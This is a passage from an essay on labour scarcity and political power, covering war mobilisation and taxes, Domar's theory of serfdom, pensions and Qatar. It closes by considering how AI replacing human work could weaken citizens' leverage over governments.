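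Scheve and Stasavage (2012), in *Democracy, War, and Wealth*, studied top inheritance tax rates between 1816 and 2000. They counted a country as mobilised for mass warfare if it was at war and had at least 2% of its population in the armed forces. They compared changes in tax rates in countries that mobilised with changes elsewhere over the same period. Mobilisation had a strong effect on these rates, while extending the vote had little.

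The top income tax rate in the United States rose from 7% in 1915 to 77% in 1918. In France, it rose from 2% in 1915 to 50% in 1920. Rates rose much less in countries that stayed neutral in the First World War. Scheve and Stasavage think that mobilisation made people receptive to a new argument, that a state which conscripted poor men to fight should also conscript rich men's wealth. Governments also needed money for the war, and the rich had money to tax. But that need alone doesn't explain why the rich paid so much more than before, because governments could have taxed everyone more heavily.

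The link between military service and the right to vote is less clear. In 1918, Britain gave the vote to nearly all men over 21, and to men of 19 or 20 who had served in the war. Before then, about two in five men could not vote. Parliament also took the vote from most conscientious objectors for five years, which suggests that it saw the vote partly as a reward for service. Yet women had to be over 30 to get the vote, so most of the young women who had worked in munitions factories had to wait until 1928.

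Elsewhere, groups often did not gain the vote when the state most needed their work or military service. New Zealand let women vote in 1893 without a major war. French women worked in factories throughout the First World War but could not vote until after 1944. More than a million Indians served overseas in the same war, and the reforms that followed gave the vote to only a few per cent of India's population. Black Americans fought in both world wars, yet southern states kept most of them from voting until the 1960s.

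Governments may have extended the vote mainly because they feared revolution. In *Workers of the World, Unite!*, Aidt and Jensen (2014) studied voting reforms in Europe between 1820 and 1938, using revolutions in neighbouring countries to estimate how much a government feared one at home. They found strong evidence that the threat of revolution led to reform, and weaker evidence that war did. The effects of fear and need are hard to separate in 1918, because the men governments had needed as soldiers were coming home with military training while revolution spread from Russia. But a government can fear people it doesn't need, at least until it has a cheap and reliable way to suppress them.

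When mass armies became less useful, ordinary people kept the vote but taxes on the rich fell. The United States ended conscription in 1973, and its top income tax rate fell from 70% in 1981 to 28% in 1988. Much else changed in those years, including ideas about how taxes affect growth, so the end of conscription may have had little to do with the tax cuts. The vote was probably safer because removing it would have meant openly taking a right from millions of people, whereas a parliament can cut a tax rate in an ordinary budget.

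### When scarce workers became serfs

Labour scarcity can also make workers less free. The economist Evsey Domar (1970), in *The Causes of Slavery or Serfdom*, argued that free land, free peasants and landowners who live off other people's work cannot all exist together. If any peasant can leave and farm good land for herself, no landowner can hire her for less than she would grow there. He then gains nothing by hiring her, so he can live off her work only if he stops her from leaving.

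His main example was Russia. In the sixteenth and seventeenth centuries, the state conquered large areas of land to the south and east and paid its cavalry officers with estates. The estates were worth little without peasants, many of whom were moving to the new land. Because the state and its officers needed the peasants so badly, the government turned them into serfs by restricting their right to leave and, in 1649, removing the time limit on recovering runaways.

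A landowner's gain from forcing someone to work can be written as

G = w − s − c

where w is what a free worker would cost, s is what it takes to keep the worker alive, and c is the cost of preventing escape and making the worker obey. The figures below are invented sacks of grain per worker per year.

| Situation | Free wage (w) | Subsistence (s) | Enforcement (c) | Gain from force (G) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
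| Many workers, little land | 6 | 5 | 2 | −1 |
| Few workers, and landowners return runaways | 10 | 5 | 2 | 3 |
| Few workers, and landowners hire each other's runaways | 10 | 5 | 6 | −1 |

When workers become scarce, free workers' wages rise, and so does the gain from forcing people to work. Whether workers end up better paid or less free then depends on how easily they can escape. Acemoglu and Wolitzky (2011) reach a similar result with a fuller model in *The Economics of Labor Coercion*. In their model, scarcity encourages coercion by raising the value of what a forced worker produces, but also discourages it by improving the worker's alternatives.

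The Black Death made workers scarce across Europe, killing perhaps a third to a half of the population between 1347 and 1351. English landowners tried to hold down wages, and a law of 1351 ordered labourers to accept pre-plague rates. The law largely failed, partly because employers broke it to attract workers. By most estimates, a labourer's daily wage bought about twice as much a century later, and serfdom in England had almost disappeared by 1500. In much of eastern Europe, landowners instead tightened their control over peasants. Poland restricted peasants' right to leave their villages in 1496, and in 1520 it required them to work at least one day a week for their lord.

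Domar recognised that England did not fit his theory, since scarce labour should have brought serfdom back there. He concluded that politics also mattered. The historian Robert Brenner (1976), in *Agrarian Class Structure and Economic Development in Pre-Industrial Europe*, made politics central, arguing that western villages had a long history of organising against their lords, while eastern villages were newer and weaker. The comparison is imperfect because much of eastern serfdom came more than a century after the plague, when western cities were buying eastern grain and landowners had a new reason to want cheap labour.

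Detailed data from smaller areas support both sides. Klein and Ogilvie (2017), in *Was Domar Right?*, examined 11,349 villages in Bohemia in 1757, where serfdom was already in force. Landlords demanded more forced labour where there was more land per worker, as Domar would expect. By contrast, Gingerich and Vogler (2021), in *Pandemics and Political Development*, found that the German-speaking areas that had lost the most people to the plague were more likely to develop inclusive local government and a more equal distribution of land. Both results make sense if a shortage of workers helps those who can leave and harms those who can't.

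In the American South, being needed gave enslaved people no say. About four million of them lived there in 1860, and the cotton that many of them grew made up more than half of American exports. Slaveholders depended on their work, and used violence and the law to stop them from leaving or bargaining over it.

### Pensioners and citizens who need not work

By contrast, democratic governments treat retired people well even though nobody depends on most of them for paid work. Under Britain's triple lock, introduced in 2011, the state pension rises each year by the highest of inflation, average earnings growth and 2.5%. If inflation and earnings growth were both 1% for ten years, wages would rise by about 10% but pensions by 28%.

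Voting is an obvious explanation for older people's political influence. In the American election of 2020, about 76% of citizens aged 65 to 74 voted, compared with 51% of those aged 18 to 24. Andrea Campbell argues in *How Policies Make Citizens* (2003) that Social Security, the American state pension, helped to create this influence by giving older people enough money and free time to take part in politics, and a benefit to defend. A group that no longer works can therefore become more powerful if it gets an income early enough.

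Votes may matter less than they seem to. *Do Democracies Have Different Public Policies than Nondemocracies?* (Mulligan, Gil and Sala-i-Martin, 2004) compared 142 countries between 1960 and 1990. Dictatorships spent about as much on pensions as democracies with similar incomes and populations. Dictators may have funded pensions to please workers, who expected to grow old themselves and had parents to support.

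A legal right to a pension also has limits. The British government suspended the earnings part of the triple lock for a year after the pandemic distorted wage figures. Greece cut pensions repeatedly after 2010, when it depended on foreign lenders who wanted it to spend less. Pensioners could still vote, but the government needed the loans more urgently than it needed their approval.

Qatar's economy could largely do without the work of its citizens. Foreigners make up nearly nine-tenths of residents and do almost all the work in private companies. They can't vote or form unions, although the economy depends on them. Qatari citizens pay no income tax and receive free healthcare and schooling, but they have little power over the ruler who provides these things. In 2021 they elected two-thirds of the national advisory council for the first time, but the government abolished those elections after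 a referendum in 2024. Qataris remain rich, so their material comfort has evidently not depended on their political influence.

### What carries over to AI

In all these cases, rulers still needed nearly everyone, at home or abroad. Oil states sold their oil to economies that ran on human work, and many hired foreign workers to do jobs their citizens did not do. Countries that stopped conscripting soldiers still needed the same people to work and pay taxes. Kulveit and colleagues point out that even the cruellest societies of the past relied on people, and eventually collapsed if they couldn't meet basic human needs. Horses did become almost entirely unnecessary, but they never had votes or property. History therefore doesn't show what happens to people's influence when they are no longer needed at all.

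Oil also freed governments from their taxpayers one country at a time. A dictator with oil still had neighbours whose governments depended on their people, and those neighbours could shelter exiles, impose sanctions or show people a better life. AI could reduce the need for people in most countries within the same few decades, which would remove much of this outside pressure. However, AI companies might keep most of the profits from AI, as foreign companies did with oil before the 1970s, and governments would then have to bargain with them for revenue.

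The evidence about existing institutions is more encouraging. Oil has entrenched dictators more clearly than it has undermined democracies, and citizens kept the vote after armies stopped needing them as soldiers. A country that is already democratic when AI takes over most work may keep elections for a long time, while a dictatorship that reaches the same point may never have to introduce them. But the longest of these precedents covers only a few decades, during which governments still depended on voters in other ways.

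Domar's argument applies most directly to the years when AI still needs some human workers. If machines could do everything except repair power lines, line crews would be very scarce, and whoever ran the machines would have reason either to pay them well or to stop them from leaving. Constant surveillance would make it cheaper to stop them. In the table above, cutting the enforcement cost from 6 sacks to 2 turns a loss of one sack per worker into a gain of three. The crews would then need somewhere to escape to, or a law that others were willing to enforce for them.

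Pensioners are protected today because a government that abandoned them would also alarm its workers, soldiers and officials, whose labour it needs. If machines did all of those jobs, the government would no longer need the labour of the people who objected.
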